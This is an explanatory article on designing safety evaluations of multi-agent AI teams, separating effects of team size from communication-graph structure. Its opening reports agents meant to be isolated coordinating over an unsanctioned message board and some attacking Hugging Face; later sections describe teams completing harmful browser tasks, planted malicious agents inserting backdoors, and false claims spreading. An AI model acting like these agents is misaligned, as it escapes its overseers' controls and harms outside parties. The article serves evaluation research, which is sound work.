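# Separating network structure from team size in safety evaluations of multi-agent AI systems

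## Background: agents, communication graphs and harm rates

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

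Researchers study group failures by running teams of agents under controlled conditions and counting how often something harmful happens. The count can depend on how many agents a team has and on which agents can message which others. Many evaluations change both at once, so readers cannot tell whether size or structure made the difference. Separating their effects requires some vocabulary from network science and a clear idea of what the evaluation counts.

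### Multi-agent systems

An agent here is a large language model (a program trained to produce text) running in a loop. It reads its instructions and any new input, writes a reply or calls a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and continues. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines these agents as making their own decisions, keeping some state private, and interacting through messages or a shared environment. Often they all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. They usually communicate in plain text, with one agent's output added to another's context (the text a model reads before it writes). Mistakes and malicious instructions can spread between agents in the same way as useful results.

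Such teams are already in ordinary use. Codex and Claude Code, the coding products of OpenAI and Anthropic, let one agent hand parts of a job to parallel subagents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that on randomly drawn program-building tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a large Anthropic team, with one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

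Testing each agent by itself may not be enough. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that models which all behave well individually can still fail as a group, because each one's output becomes another's input. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, but Hagag and colleagues measured one case. They gave 100 harmful browser requests to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first working alone and then as a team of specialists for navigating, filling in forms, scrolling and clicking. Another agent, the orchestrator, split up the task, handed out the parts and relayed messages. The lone agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks and the team 31%. In the example the researchers trace in detail, the lone agent refused the whole request, while the specialists carried out small browser steps without objecting.

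### What a safety evaluation counts

The harm rate is the share of test runs that end in an outcome the evaluation counts as harmful. A run is one attempt by the whole team at one task. If 30 out of 200 runs end in harm, the harm rate is 15%. Papers about deliberate attacks usually call this the attack success rate. Evaluations differ a good deal in which outcomes they count as harmful.

A harm rate can count only the runs in which the system finished a harmful task, or all runs in which it took any harmful action. Hagag and colleagues sort each run into one of four outcomes: the system refused while planning, refused during execution, took some harmful action without finishing the task, or finished the harmful task. The shares were 75%, 1%, 14% and 10% for GPT-4o alone, and 45%, 2%, 22% and 31% for the team with four specialists. The team's harm rate is about three times the lone agent's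 if only finished tasks count (31% against 10%), and a little over twice if any harmful action counts (53% against 24%).

Other evaluations follow an error as it spreads. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, track a single false claim and say that an agent has adopted it once the agent's output either states the claim or depends on it. Their measure of spread in a team of n agents at round t is

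S(t) = (1/n) × [s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + sₙ(t)],

where sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by then. The team has reached "false consensus" when S(t) stays above a preset threshold for a set number of rounds. Final answers alone can hide this kind of movement, since, as Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, point out, quite different patterns of adopting and correcting an error may lead to the same verdict on the last answer. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, give an instance. In one of their five-agent networks they replaced four agents' answers with biased ones just before the last round. About 10% of the agents' subsequent decisions changed, but only 5% of the team's decisions did, because a majority vote absorbed much of the change.

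A third outcome is that a group abandons something it had already agreed on. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) use the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each tries to produce the same word as its partner, until the population settles on one word. The researchers then plant agents that always use the other word, and look for the smallest share of them that flips the population in half of the runs. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, the median share was 3% when the planted agents held those positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. The researchers therefore fix the harm rate at 50% and measure the size of the attack needed to reach it. Each population had 10,000 simulated agents, which followed response probabilities that earlier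 work had extracted from four language models.

Safety evaluations also need a rule for turning the behaviour of several agents into one verdict per run. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for multi-agent safety tests, scores each agent 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned steps towards it and 1 if it carried out harmful actions. A run counts towards the attack success rate if at least one agent scores 1. A second measure, propagation depth, is the average score over all agents.

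These two measures respond differently to team size. Suppose the agents never communicate, and each independently does the harmful thing in 5% of runs and refuses in the rest. The chance that at least one of n agents does it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 14% for three agents and 34% for eight. The expected average score stays at 0.05. Going from three agents to eight therefore more than doubles the harm rate under the any-agent rule, although no agent has become more dangerous. The unit of counting can also vary. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies agents that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text, defines attack success rate as a percentage of responses. This equals the percentage of runs if the evaluator scores one response per run, but can differ if the evaluator scores several per run.

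### Graph terms

A graph is a set of points (nodes) and a set of links (edges) between pairs of them. A communication graph has one node per agent and an edge wherever one agent's output can reach another without a third agent passing it on. In the Fermat team, all 1,000 agents could leave notes in the same database, as Martin explains. A database is not an agent, so every pair of agents has an edge, 499,500 in all, however few of them the agents used. The team's instructions describe a lead and its helpers, so a graph drawn from them alone would have only 999 edges, all meeting at the lead.

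Edges can be one-way or two-way. Xie and colleagues draw an arrow from one agent to another when the first agent's output enters the second's context. *Topology Matters* (2025), a paper on information leakage from agents' memories, also uses arrows in its notation, although its agents communicate in both directions. The figures below are based on two-way links, with each linked pair counted once.

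The degree of a node is its number of neighbours. Every edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the degrees in a graph with m edges add up to 2m, a standard result that the MIT lecture notes *Introduction to Network Models* include. From this follow the two usual measures of connectivity:

mean degree = 2m / n

density = m / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2m / [n(n − 1)]

Density is the share of possible edges that the graph has, from 0 to 1. In a team of n agents, mean degree = density × (n − 1). Two teams of different sizes can therefore have the same density or the same mean degree, but not both, unless neither has any edges.

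Connections may also be spread very unevenly around the average. The figures above from Passaro and colleagues come from a network with a mean degree of 8.64, yet about half of its agents have only four or five neighbours and 2.5% have between 36 and 100. Network scientists call such highly connected nodes hubs.

Path length is the number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes. The diameter is the largest path length in the graph, and therefore the most steps a message may need. At each step after the first, another agent reads and rewrites the message, and may correct an error or add one.

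Centralisation measures how much a graph depends on its best-connected node. The common version subtracts each node's degree from the highest degree in the graph, adds up the differences and divides by (n − 1)(n − 2), the largest total that any connected graph of n nodes can reach. The result is 1 when every edge connects to a single hub and 0 when all nodes have the same number of neighbours.

### Four standard graphs

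Most evaluations use a few common graph shapes. In a chain, each agent is linked only to the agents immediately before and after it. A ring is a chain whose two ends are linked. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, which have no links among themselves. In a complete graph, which many papers call a mesh or "fully connected", every agent is linked to every other.

These shapes correspond to real designs. *MESA* (2026), a study of which communication channels most need protection, describes pipelines as chains and centralised workflows as hubs with spokes. *ST-EVO* (2026) classes MetaGPT and ChatDev, two frameworks for building software with teams of agents, as chains, and AutoGen, a general-purpose framework, as a star.

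| Team size (n) | Graph | Edges | Density | Mean degree | Longest shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chain | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 | Ring | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 3 | Star | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 3 | Complete | 3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 5 | Chain | 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 4 |
| 5 | Ring | 5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | Star | 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 5 | Complete | 10 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 8 | Chain | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 7 |
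| 8 | Ring | 8 | 0.29 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 8 | Star | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 8 | Complete | 28 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1 |

With three agents, the chain, star, ring and complete graph reduce to two distinct graphs. A chain of three is a star whose hub is the middle agent, and a ring of three is complete because it links every pair. An evaluation with three-agent teams cannot compare a chain with a star unless the two differ in something other than the graph, such as the order in which the agents speak.

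At larger sizes the chain and the star still have the same number of edges, and so the same density and mean degree, but their path lengths differ. At n = 8 the longest route is seven steps in the chain and two in the star. Centralisation is 1 for the star at every size, while for the chain it falls from 1 at n = 3 to 0.17 at n = 5 and 0.05 at n = 8. The ring's mean degree stays at 2 as it grows, but its density falls from 1.00 at n = 3 to 0.29 at n = 8.

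It is unclear whether dense or sparse communication graphs are safer. Bisconti and colleagues expect dense graphs to spread errors quickly but also to help agents coordinate. They expect sparse graphs to contain errors but make it harder for the group to correct them.

Topology names are a poor guide to what an evaluator built. *COOP²* (2026), a paper on cooperation between agents, uses "chain" for a graph in which agents speak in turn and each broadcasts to all who follow. Every pair is therefore linked, so five agents have ten edges, whereas an ordinary chain of five has four. In the "mesh" of Chataigner and colleagues, each of the five agents receives answers from only three others, so the graph is not complete. Some of its links must also be one-way, because if all were two-way, the five agents' degrees would sum to 15, and the degrees in an undirected graph must sum to an even number.

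### A chain of three against a mesh of eight

Consider an invented evaluation of two teams that write software. In the first, a planner writes to a coder and the coder to a reviewer, who submits the program. In the second, eight agents with identical instructions each draft a program, read one another's drafts, revise twice and vote on which version to submit. The evaluator makes one agent in each team malicious (in the chain, the planner), sets both teams the same 200 tasks and counts the runs in which the submitted program contains a backdoor. The chain submits one in 24 runs, a harm rate of 12%, and the mesh in 76, or 38%. It would be natural to report that denser communication makes teams less safe. But the two teams differ in all of the following ways:

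- Team size is 3 in the chain and 8 in the mesh.
- The chain has 2 edges and the mesh 28. Density is 0.67 against 1.00, and mean degree 1.33 against 7.
- The longest shortest path is 2 against 1. The reviewer learns of the planner's ideas only through the coder, whereas everyone in the mesh reads everyone else's own words.
- Centralisation is 1 against 0, as the three-agent chain is also a star.
- Messages in the chain run one way. Agents in the mesh can answer back, and can change their minds after reading the replies.
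- The malicious agent makes up a third of one team and an eighth of the other. It has one direct reader in the chain and seven in the mesh.
- The chain needs 3 turns of writing and passes on 2 messages. The mesh needs 24 turns and passes on 112 messages, 56 before each revision. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that a change of graph changes the volume of communication unless the experimenter fixes a budget.
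- The chain has three specialised roles and the mesh has one role eight times over.
- One agent decides what the chain submits, and a vote decides in the mesh. The same difference runs through the five graphs of Chataigner and colleagues, where the fully connected network and the mesh vote and the other three leave the decision to a single agent.

Some of these differences follow from the graphs, since a complete graph of eight agents always has 28 edges. The evaluator chose the roles, the number of revisions and the vote, and could have made them the same in both teams. Which differences to remove depends on the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

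## State which effect is to be measured and what is held fixed

When adding agents to a team, the evaluator must decide whom the new agents can message, how much work they get and how they count towards the result. Each set of decisions gives a different comparison, so "the effect of team size" is ambiguous until the evaluator states what stays constant as the team grows.

### Density and mean degree cannot both stay constant

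Density is mean degree as a share of the n − 1 neighbours that an agent could have, so

mean degree = density × (n − 1)

The identity also holds for one-way links. *On the Question of Effective Sample Size in Network Modeling* (2011) defines mean degree as links divided by n and density as links divided by n(n − 1), so mean degree is again density times n − 1.

A ring of five agents has a density of 0.5 and a mean degree of 2. If the team doubles to ten and density stays at 0.5, mean degree rises to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. (A real graph would have 22 or 23 edges, because half of the 45 possible edges is 22.5.) If each agent keeps two neighbours instead, ten agents have ten edges, and density falls to 10/45, or 0.22.

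The measured effect of adding agents can depend on whether a study fixes degree (the number of peers each agent reads) or density (the share of the team each agent reads). Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, solve maths problems, read one another's answers and revise. They measured how varied a team's answers were, on a scale where a unanimous team scores 1 and a team split evenly among four answers scores 4. When every agent read every other, the score levelled off near 1.8, even with 30 agents. When each agent read a fixed number of peers, the score kept growing with team size n, roughly as n^0.39 with one peer and n^0.25 with nine. The fixed-degree teams revised five times and the others twice, but extra revision generally made agents agree more, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

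Holding mean degree constant suits questions about the load on one agent or the first step of an error's spread. Krivitsky, Handcock and Morris (2010), in *Adjusting for Network Size and Composition Effects in Exponential-Family Random Graph Models*, prefer it for human social networks because people have limited time for relationships, and at fixed density each person's number of ties would grow without limit as the network grew. Language-model agents have a similar constraint because their contexts are limited. *MACRO-LLM* (2026), which presents a framework for teams whose members see only part of their surroundings, states that communication per agent need not grow with the team if degree stays constant.

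Degree also determines how many agents read a false claim first-hand. In the six-agent experiment in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, one-third of the agents that read a planted claim directly adopted it, whether agents had two, four or five neighbours. The average number of agents adopting the claim at the first step therefore rose with degree, from 0.67 to 1.33 and 1.67. The fraction stayed constant because of the experiment's design, since the model followed the reliability scores it saw, but the average would rise in proportion to degree for any fixed chance of adoption.

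*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold in the same units. It studies searches in which one agent's failed test can rule out hypotheses that other agents hold. Above a critical degree, agents discard wrong hypotheses faster than they generate new ones. For the kind of search that benefits most from communication, the formula for this critical degree does not include team size, provided each agent has the same testing budget. In the paper's simplest task, the formula gives about 5.5 neighbours, which is a density of 0.14 in a team of 40 and 0.50 in a team of 12. Rule-based agents matched the theory closely, but language models matched it only in part.

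Holding density constant suits designs in which each agent hears from a set share of the team. The most common case is an open channel that everyone reads, where density is 1 at every size. Fixed density also makes some graph statistics easier to compare across sizes. *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) simulated networks and divided their path lengths and clustering (how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other) by the values for random graphs. These ratios depended much less on size at fixed density than at fixed degree, but some other measures depended more on size at fixed density.

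An operator may want to hold neither density nor mean degree fixed. In a product with one lead agent and a variable number of helpers, going from five agents to eight lowers density from 0.40 to 0.25 and raises mean degree from 1.60 to 1.75. If the operator wants to know the effect of starting three more helpers, the estimate should include both changes.

Similar choices arise for other quantities:

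- Tokens can stay constant per agent, so that a larger team uses more, or per team, so that each agent gets less.
- Total work can grow with the team or stay constant, as when Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, matched the maximum number of iterations across systems and so gave each agent fewer in a larger team.
- The number of compromised agents can stay constant, so that they become a smaller share of a growing team, or their share can stay constant, so that their number grows.

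### A five-agent graph has no eight-agent version

A five-agent graph doesn't define connections for additional agents, so an evaluator who wants to run it with eight has to decide how to connect the other three. If the graph is a ring, for example, the new agents could join the ring, all attach to the same member, or link to every other agent. The first two options each give eight edges, but in the second, one agent has five neighbours. The third gives 23 edges.

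To compare the same structure at two team sizes, the evaluator needs a wiring rule that can produce a graph for any number of agents. Van Wijk and colleagues define two networks as sharing a topology if the same generating model produced them, whatever their size and mean degree. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) applies this idea to agents, testing several classes of graph with 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents while keeping the model, prompts and stopping criteria the same.

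Even when the rule for building the network is held fixed, its other properties can still change with team size. In a ring, the longest shortest path between two agents grows from two steps with five agents to five steps with ten. The evaluator can instead compare graphs by measured properties such as path length or centralisation, but the usual range of these also depends on size. *Empirical Reference Distributions for Networks of Different Size* (2015) gives an example in which two census-tract networks swapped ranks on degree centrality after adjustment for size. Van Wijk and colleagues tried several corrections and found none that was fully unbiased. It is safest to report both the rule and the property values it produced at each size.

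### The effects in causal terms

A potential outcome is the result that a run would have under a given condition, whether or not anyone tries that condition. As *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* explains, a doctor who treats a patient can never observe how the same patient would have done without treatment. An evaluator of AI agents can repeat a task from the same starting point, but the outcome may still vary by chance. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), a controlled test of how messages affect an agent's safety, the agent chose different actions across runs with identical prompts in 14 of 192 cases. Evaluators therefore compare averages over many runs.

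Let H(n, k) be the expected harm rate when the evaluator sets team size to n and mean degree to k, with the wiring rule and everything else specified. The specification matters because a label such as "using ten agents" can cover several treatments. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of "starting breastfeeding", a label at least as precise as "using ten agents" that still leaves open whether breastfeeding lasts weeks or months and whether it includes supplements.

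The *total effect* of team size is the change in harm when the evaluator changes n and lets other properties change as a result. When a complete graph grows from five agents to ten, the total effect is H(10, 9) − H(5, 4).

A *controlled direct effect* is the effect of changing one factor while the experimenter sets another to a chosen value. With mean degree set to 2, the controlled direct effect of team size is H(10, 2) − H(5, 2). There may be a different effect for each degree, and another set for fixed densities. Keeping density at 0.5 gives H(10, 4.5) − H(5, 2), which splits into two parts:

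H(10, 4.5) − H(5, 2) = [H(10, 2) − H(5, 2)] + [H(10, 4.5) − H(10, 2)]

The first bracket is the effect of more agents at the same degree, and the second is the effect of more neighbours at the same team size. A study that runs only the two teams on the left cannot separate these effects. It also needs a third team of ten agents with two neighbours each.

Two factors have an *interaction* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Zhu's results show how to calculate one. In each team, only the executor agent could act, and the others could send it a recommendation. Zhu generated the recommendation once, then gave the executor that recommendation, a neutral placebo in the same format, or nothing. The table shows how often the executor broke a policy on tasks where it could have found a safe action without help.

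| What the executor received | 2 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Real message | 31.7% | 21.4% |
| Placebo | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| No message | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Going from two agents to four lowered the violation rate by 10.3 percentage points with real messages and raised it by 0.1 points with no messages. The interaction is the difference between these changes, −10.4 points. It should not be attributed to team size alone, because the two-agent team had a planner and an executor, while the four-agent team had two specialists, a coordinator and an executor. The bottom row is flat because only one agent acts at either size, so a larger team has no extra chances to do harm.

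### The unconnected team as a baseline

Many evaluations compare a team with a lone agent. Zhu argues that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of messages, because roles, available information and the number of model calls may also change. In Zhu's data, a single agent given four passes at the task broke policy in 0.7% of cases, and the communicating team of four did so in 21.4%, but the single agent had no separate recommendation to follow.

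A better baseline is an unconnected team, in which the same number of agents work on the same task without communicating and a fixed rule combines their outputs. Comparing this team with a lone agent measures the combined effect of team size and the combining rule. Comparing it with a connected team measures the effect of communication, if everything else matches.

Numbers alone can have a large effect. In the earlier example, where each agent independently does harm in 5% of runs and one harmful agent is enough for the run to count, the team's harm rate is

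1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 5% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 23% for five agents and 40% for ten. So if an evaluator doubles a connected team from five agents to ten and its harm rate rises from 23% to 40%, the increase is not yet evidence that communication had any effect.

Majority voting reverses the effect of team size. If a run counts as harmful only when most agents choose the harmful option, with a coin flip to settle ties, the rate falls from 0.12% with five agents to 0.003% with ten. This reversal holds only if each agent chooses the harmful option less than half the time. At a probability of 0.6, the rate rises from 68% with five agents to 73% with ten.

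These calculations assume that every task is equally risky, and real tasks are not. Suppose agents do harm half the time on one task in ten and never on the rest. Each agent's average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one does harm is now 9.7% with five agents and 10.0% with ten. The general formula for agents that do not communicate is the average over tasks of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

where pᵢ is one agent's probability of harm on task i. For a given overall average, this is highest when all tasks carry the same risk, so 1 − 0.95ⁿ is an upper limit. An evaluator can estimate each pᵢ by running a single agent many times, or can run the unconnected team directly.

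Copies of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Bertalanič and Fortuna quantify this with a formula from survey statistics, in which n agents whose answers have correlation ρ are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent agents. On difficult multiple-choice questions, their agents' answers had a correlation of about 0.97 before the agents exchanged any messages, which makes 30 agents equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

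Communication can then remove some of the independence that remains. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), teams of three agents either debated for twelve rounds or spent twelve rounds reconsidering their own answers alone. Afterwards, a team that had debated was worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for a team whose agents had worked alone. A majority vote therefore loses most of its value after debate, even though the number of voters is the same.

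The baseline also needs as many turns as the connected team. On the maths problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that accuracy rose by 16.4 percentage points when agents debated and by 18.2 points when they only reread their own answers. Debate would have looked like a large improvement if it had been compared with a team that answered once.

The teams being compared must also combine their outputs by the same rule. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates voting from message exchange in multi-agent debate and finds that voting accounts for most of the gain. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks as a single agent and 76.9% when several copies voted without exchanging messages. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) finds that debate can do worse than a vote on the initial answers, as it always did on one set of common-sense questions. Kim and colleagues joined the outputs of agents in "independent"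 teams end to end without a vote, while their "decentralised" teams debated to a consensus, so comparing the two changes both the combining rule and the communication.

An unconnected team has a mean degree of 0, so it can be the first point on a scale of connectivity. Zheng and colleagues use it this way, giving each of 40 agents 0, 8, 16, 24 or 39 neighbours. They also describe a password-guessing task on which more agents should help. Communication should help only by preventing duplicate guesses, because a wrong guess reveals nothing about the other possible passwords.

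### Nominal groups in psychology

Psychologists have used this baseline since the 1950s. The advertising executive Alex Osborn had claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this, Taylor, Berry and Block (1958), in *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?*, had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicates once. Such a pool is called a nominal group. According to Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, the nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

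Comparing real groups with lone individuals would have hidden this effect, since four people in a room can easily produce more ideas than one person but fewer than four people working apart. The result has held up well. Of 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe list, 18 favoured nominal groups, whose members work apart, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

Bouchard and Hare (1970) added team size to the design, comparing real and nominal groups of five, seven and nine. They expected the gap between the two to narrow as groups grew, but it widened, which is an interaction between size and communication. They could detect this interaction only because they had nominal groups of every size.

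The baseline did not explain why real groups did worse. Diehl and Stroebe needed four further experiments to find the cause, and traced most of the loss to people having to speak one at a time. Agents that write in parallel do not have this problem, so the brainstorming results do not indicate how large the effect of communication will be in an AI team.

### A sentence to write before the first run

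An evaluator can settle most of these choices by completing one sentence before collecting any data:

> For *these tasks and models*, we estimate how much *the harm rate, counted by this rule*, changes when *one factor* goes from *this value* to *that value* under *this wiring rule*. We hold *these quantities* constant and let *these other quantities* change. We compare the result with unconnected teams of the same sizes.

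For the ring, a completed version might read:

> We estimate how the share of runs that submit a program with a backdoor changes when a team arranged in a ring grows from 5 to 10 agents, using one model and 200 programming tasks. We hold constant the mean degree (2), tokens per agent, the number of compromised agents (1), roles and majority voting. We let density fall from 0.50 to 0.22, the longest shortest path rise from 2 to 5 steps, and the compromised share fall from 20% to 10%. We compare the result with that for unconnected teams of the same sizes.

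## Vary the number of agents under one wiring rule

The ring example compares teams of 5 and 10 agents, so it gives a single difference. An evaluator cannot tell from it what happens with 7 agents or 20. To get a curve, the evaluator can take five steps:

1. Choose one wiring rule and use it at every size.
2. Run at least four sizes, each about double the last, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32.
3. Build every team from identical agents, with the same model, instructions and tools.
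4. Let the work grow with the team, so that each agent always has the same amount to do.
5. At each size, run an unconnected team on the same work and combine its outputs by the same rule.

This produces two curves of harm rate against team size, one for connected teams and the other for unconnected teams. If the gap between the curves changes with team size, size and communication interact, as in Bouchard and Hare's brainstorming experiment. Of the four studies below, only the one by Bertalanič and Fortuna meets all five conditions, and it measures the variety and accuracy of answers, not harm.

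### At least four sizes

Testing four team sizes, each double the last, covers an eightfold range and can reveal a rise that flattens or reverses. Two sizes can't reveal this because a straight line fits any two points, and with three it is hard to tell a plateau from a noisy estimate. Most studies compare one agent with a group of a single fixed size, although Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine.

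*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of group sizes, from 2 to about 10,000 agents, using the same naming game as Passaro and colleagues. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent then sees its partner's word, and it remembers its last five meetings. Agents are instructed to maximise their own points, with no mention of a wider group, yet nearly every group ends up using a single word. Any agent can meet any other, so the communication graph is complete at every size. Each agent takes part in two meetings per round on average, however large the group.

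Querying a language model for every choice in a group of 10,000 would be too expensive. But with two words and five remembered meetings, an agent has only 1,365 possible memory states, so the researchers gave a model a prompt for each state, recorded the probability of each word, and let simulated agents draw their words from these probabilities. They did this for four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven word pairs that earlier work had found sensitive to bias, such as "man" and "woman". The simulations agreed closely with runs that queried the models directly.

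In one case, agents based on GPT-4o are about equally likely to choose "White" or "African" before their first meeting. The table shows how often groups of these agents settled on "African".

| Group size | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups settling on "African" | 59.9% | 72.0% | 98.1% | 100% |

Going from 3 agents to 10 adds 12 percentage points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 2. Above a certain size, every group that agreed on a word agreed on the same one. That size was 2 agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". For two of the word pairs, large Llama groups did not always agree.

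Group size can also change the direction of a bias. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". An evaluator who tested only groups of two and four would have missed the reversal.

Flint and colleagues explain the pattern by the shrinking role of chance. In a group of three, a few early matches can fill everyone's memory with one word, so either word may win. In a large group these accidents average out, and an equation predicts how the group develops:

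dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. For most models and word pairs, either agreement is stable on only one of the two words, or it is stable on both and the group's starting point leads to the favoured word.

Voting alone would produce part of this pattern, since a majority vote strengthens a shared preference more in larger teams. But a vote among independent agents with no preference would stay at 50% at every team size, and a vote among independent agents with a preference would never reverse it. The GPT-4o and Llama results therefore depend on interaction between the agents.

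"Misalignment" in the paper's title means a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on. Flint and colleagues state that this does not correspond directly to misalignment with human values, and they take no position on which words a group should choose. A group that settles on the word "gay" has harmed nobody. The study is good evidence that a group's behaviour can change sharply with size, but it does not measure how often harm occurs or identify a dangerous team size. It is unclear how far the results apply to richer conversation. When agents added short justifications for their choices, bias still grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet determined whether reversals occur.

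### Work that grows with the team

If the task stays the same as the team grows, each agent has less to do. The evaluator then cannot separate the effect of more agents from the effect of less work per agent.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 programming runs with teams of 1 to 16 agents. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and any agent could message any other. For one task, the researchers split a program's specification into four parts and distributed them among the agents, so the team had to reassemble it. For the other, they gave each agent one or more consecutive steps of a four-step data-processing chain.

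When eight agents share a specification in four parts, four of them hold no part. These four sent 62% of all messages, 13.7 each per run against 8.4 for the agents with a part, because they had to ask the others for everything. Destefanis and Aste kept these overstaffed teams on purpose, since real projects often have more people than the work needs, but they warn against inferring a scaling law from them. In a safety evaluation, agents without a part could also affect the harm rate, for instance by passing a false claim from one agent to another.

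The researchers also built chains of eight and sixteen steps, long enough to give every agent something to do. On the sixteen-step chain, teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents sent 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages per run. The number of messages stopped growing after eight agents even though no agent was idle. The largest teams mostly broadcast to the whole team instead of messaging a named agent. Between 8 and 16 agents, direct messages fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0.

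But the total work on these chains is still fixed. On the sixteen-step chain, each agent has four steps in a team of 4, two in a team of 8 and one in a team of 16, so the effect of team size can't be separated from the effect of work per agent.

In the eight-step chain, which calculates invoices, teams of two and four agents each succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight failed all ten, every time because of rounding. In the teams of eight, the agent with step 7 had instructions to pass on the tax unrounded, and the agent with step 8 to round everything once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent held both steps and saw both instructions. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run but never settled it.

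The failure came from splitting steps 7 and 8 between two agents. A team of eight could have avoided that split on a longer chain with two steps per agent, so the success rates alone don't show that eight agents are too many. The table compares three ways of assigning work.

| Assignment | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four parts in total | 1 part each | 4 agents have none | 12 agents have none |
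| Sixteen steps in total | 4 steps each | 2 steps each | 1 step each |
| Two steps per agent | 8 steps in total | 16 steps in total | 32 steps in total |

Only the last row keeps each agent's share constant, but longer tasks create more chances for harm. If every step has an independent 1% risk, the chance of harm during a run is 8% for 8 steps and 28% for 32, even if the agents never communicate. The evaluator should report harm per step as well as per run, and give the unconnected team the same amount of work. Tasks in which every agent answers the same question avoid this problem, because each agent always has one question to answer.

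### Identical agents

When each new agent brings a new role, size and division of labour change together, as in Zhu's comparison of teams of two and four. Similarly, adding agents that run on different models can change the mix of models along with team size. Bertalanič and Fortuna had 30 agents debate maths problems and scored the variety of their answers on the scale described earlier, where a unanimous team scores 1. The team scored 1.79 when all 30 ran on the same model and 2.25 when ten ran on each of three models. An evaluator can still measure the effect of size in mixed teams by keeping the proportion of each model constant, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did with equal thirds in teams of 3 to 30.

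A job title seems to matter much less. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator and changed nothing else. Messages did not concentrate on that agent, and these teams did not reliably succeed more often. The researchers had expected a coordinator to help when two agents held contradictory rules. In a rerun with eight agents, teams facing such a contradiction succeeded in 69 of 91 runs without a named coordinator and 69 of 93 with one. These results apply only to the title, since the coordinator had no control over who could message whom.

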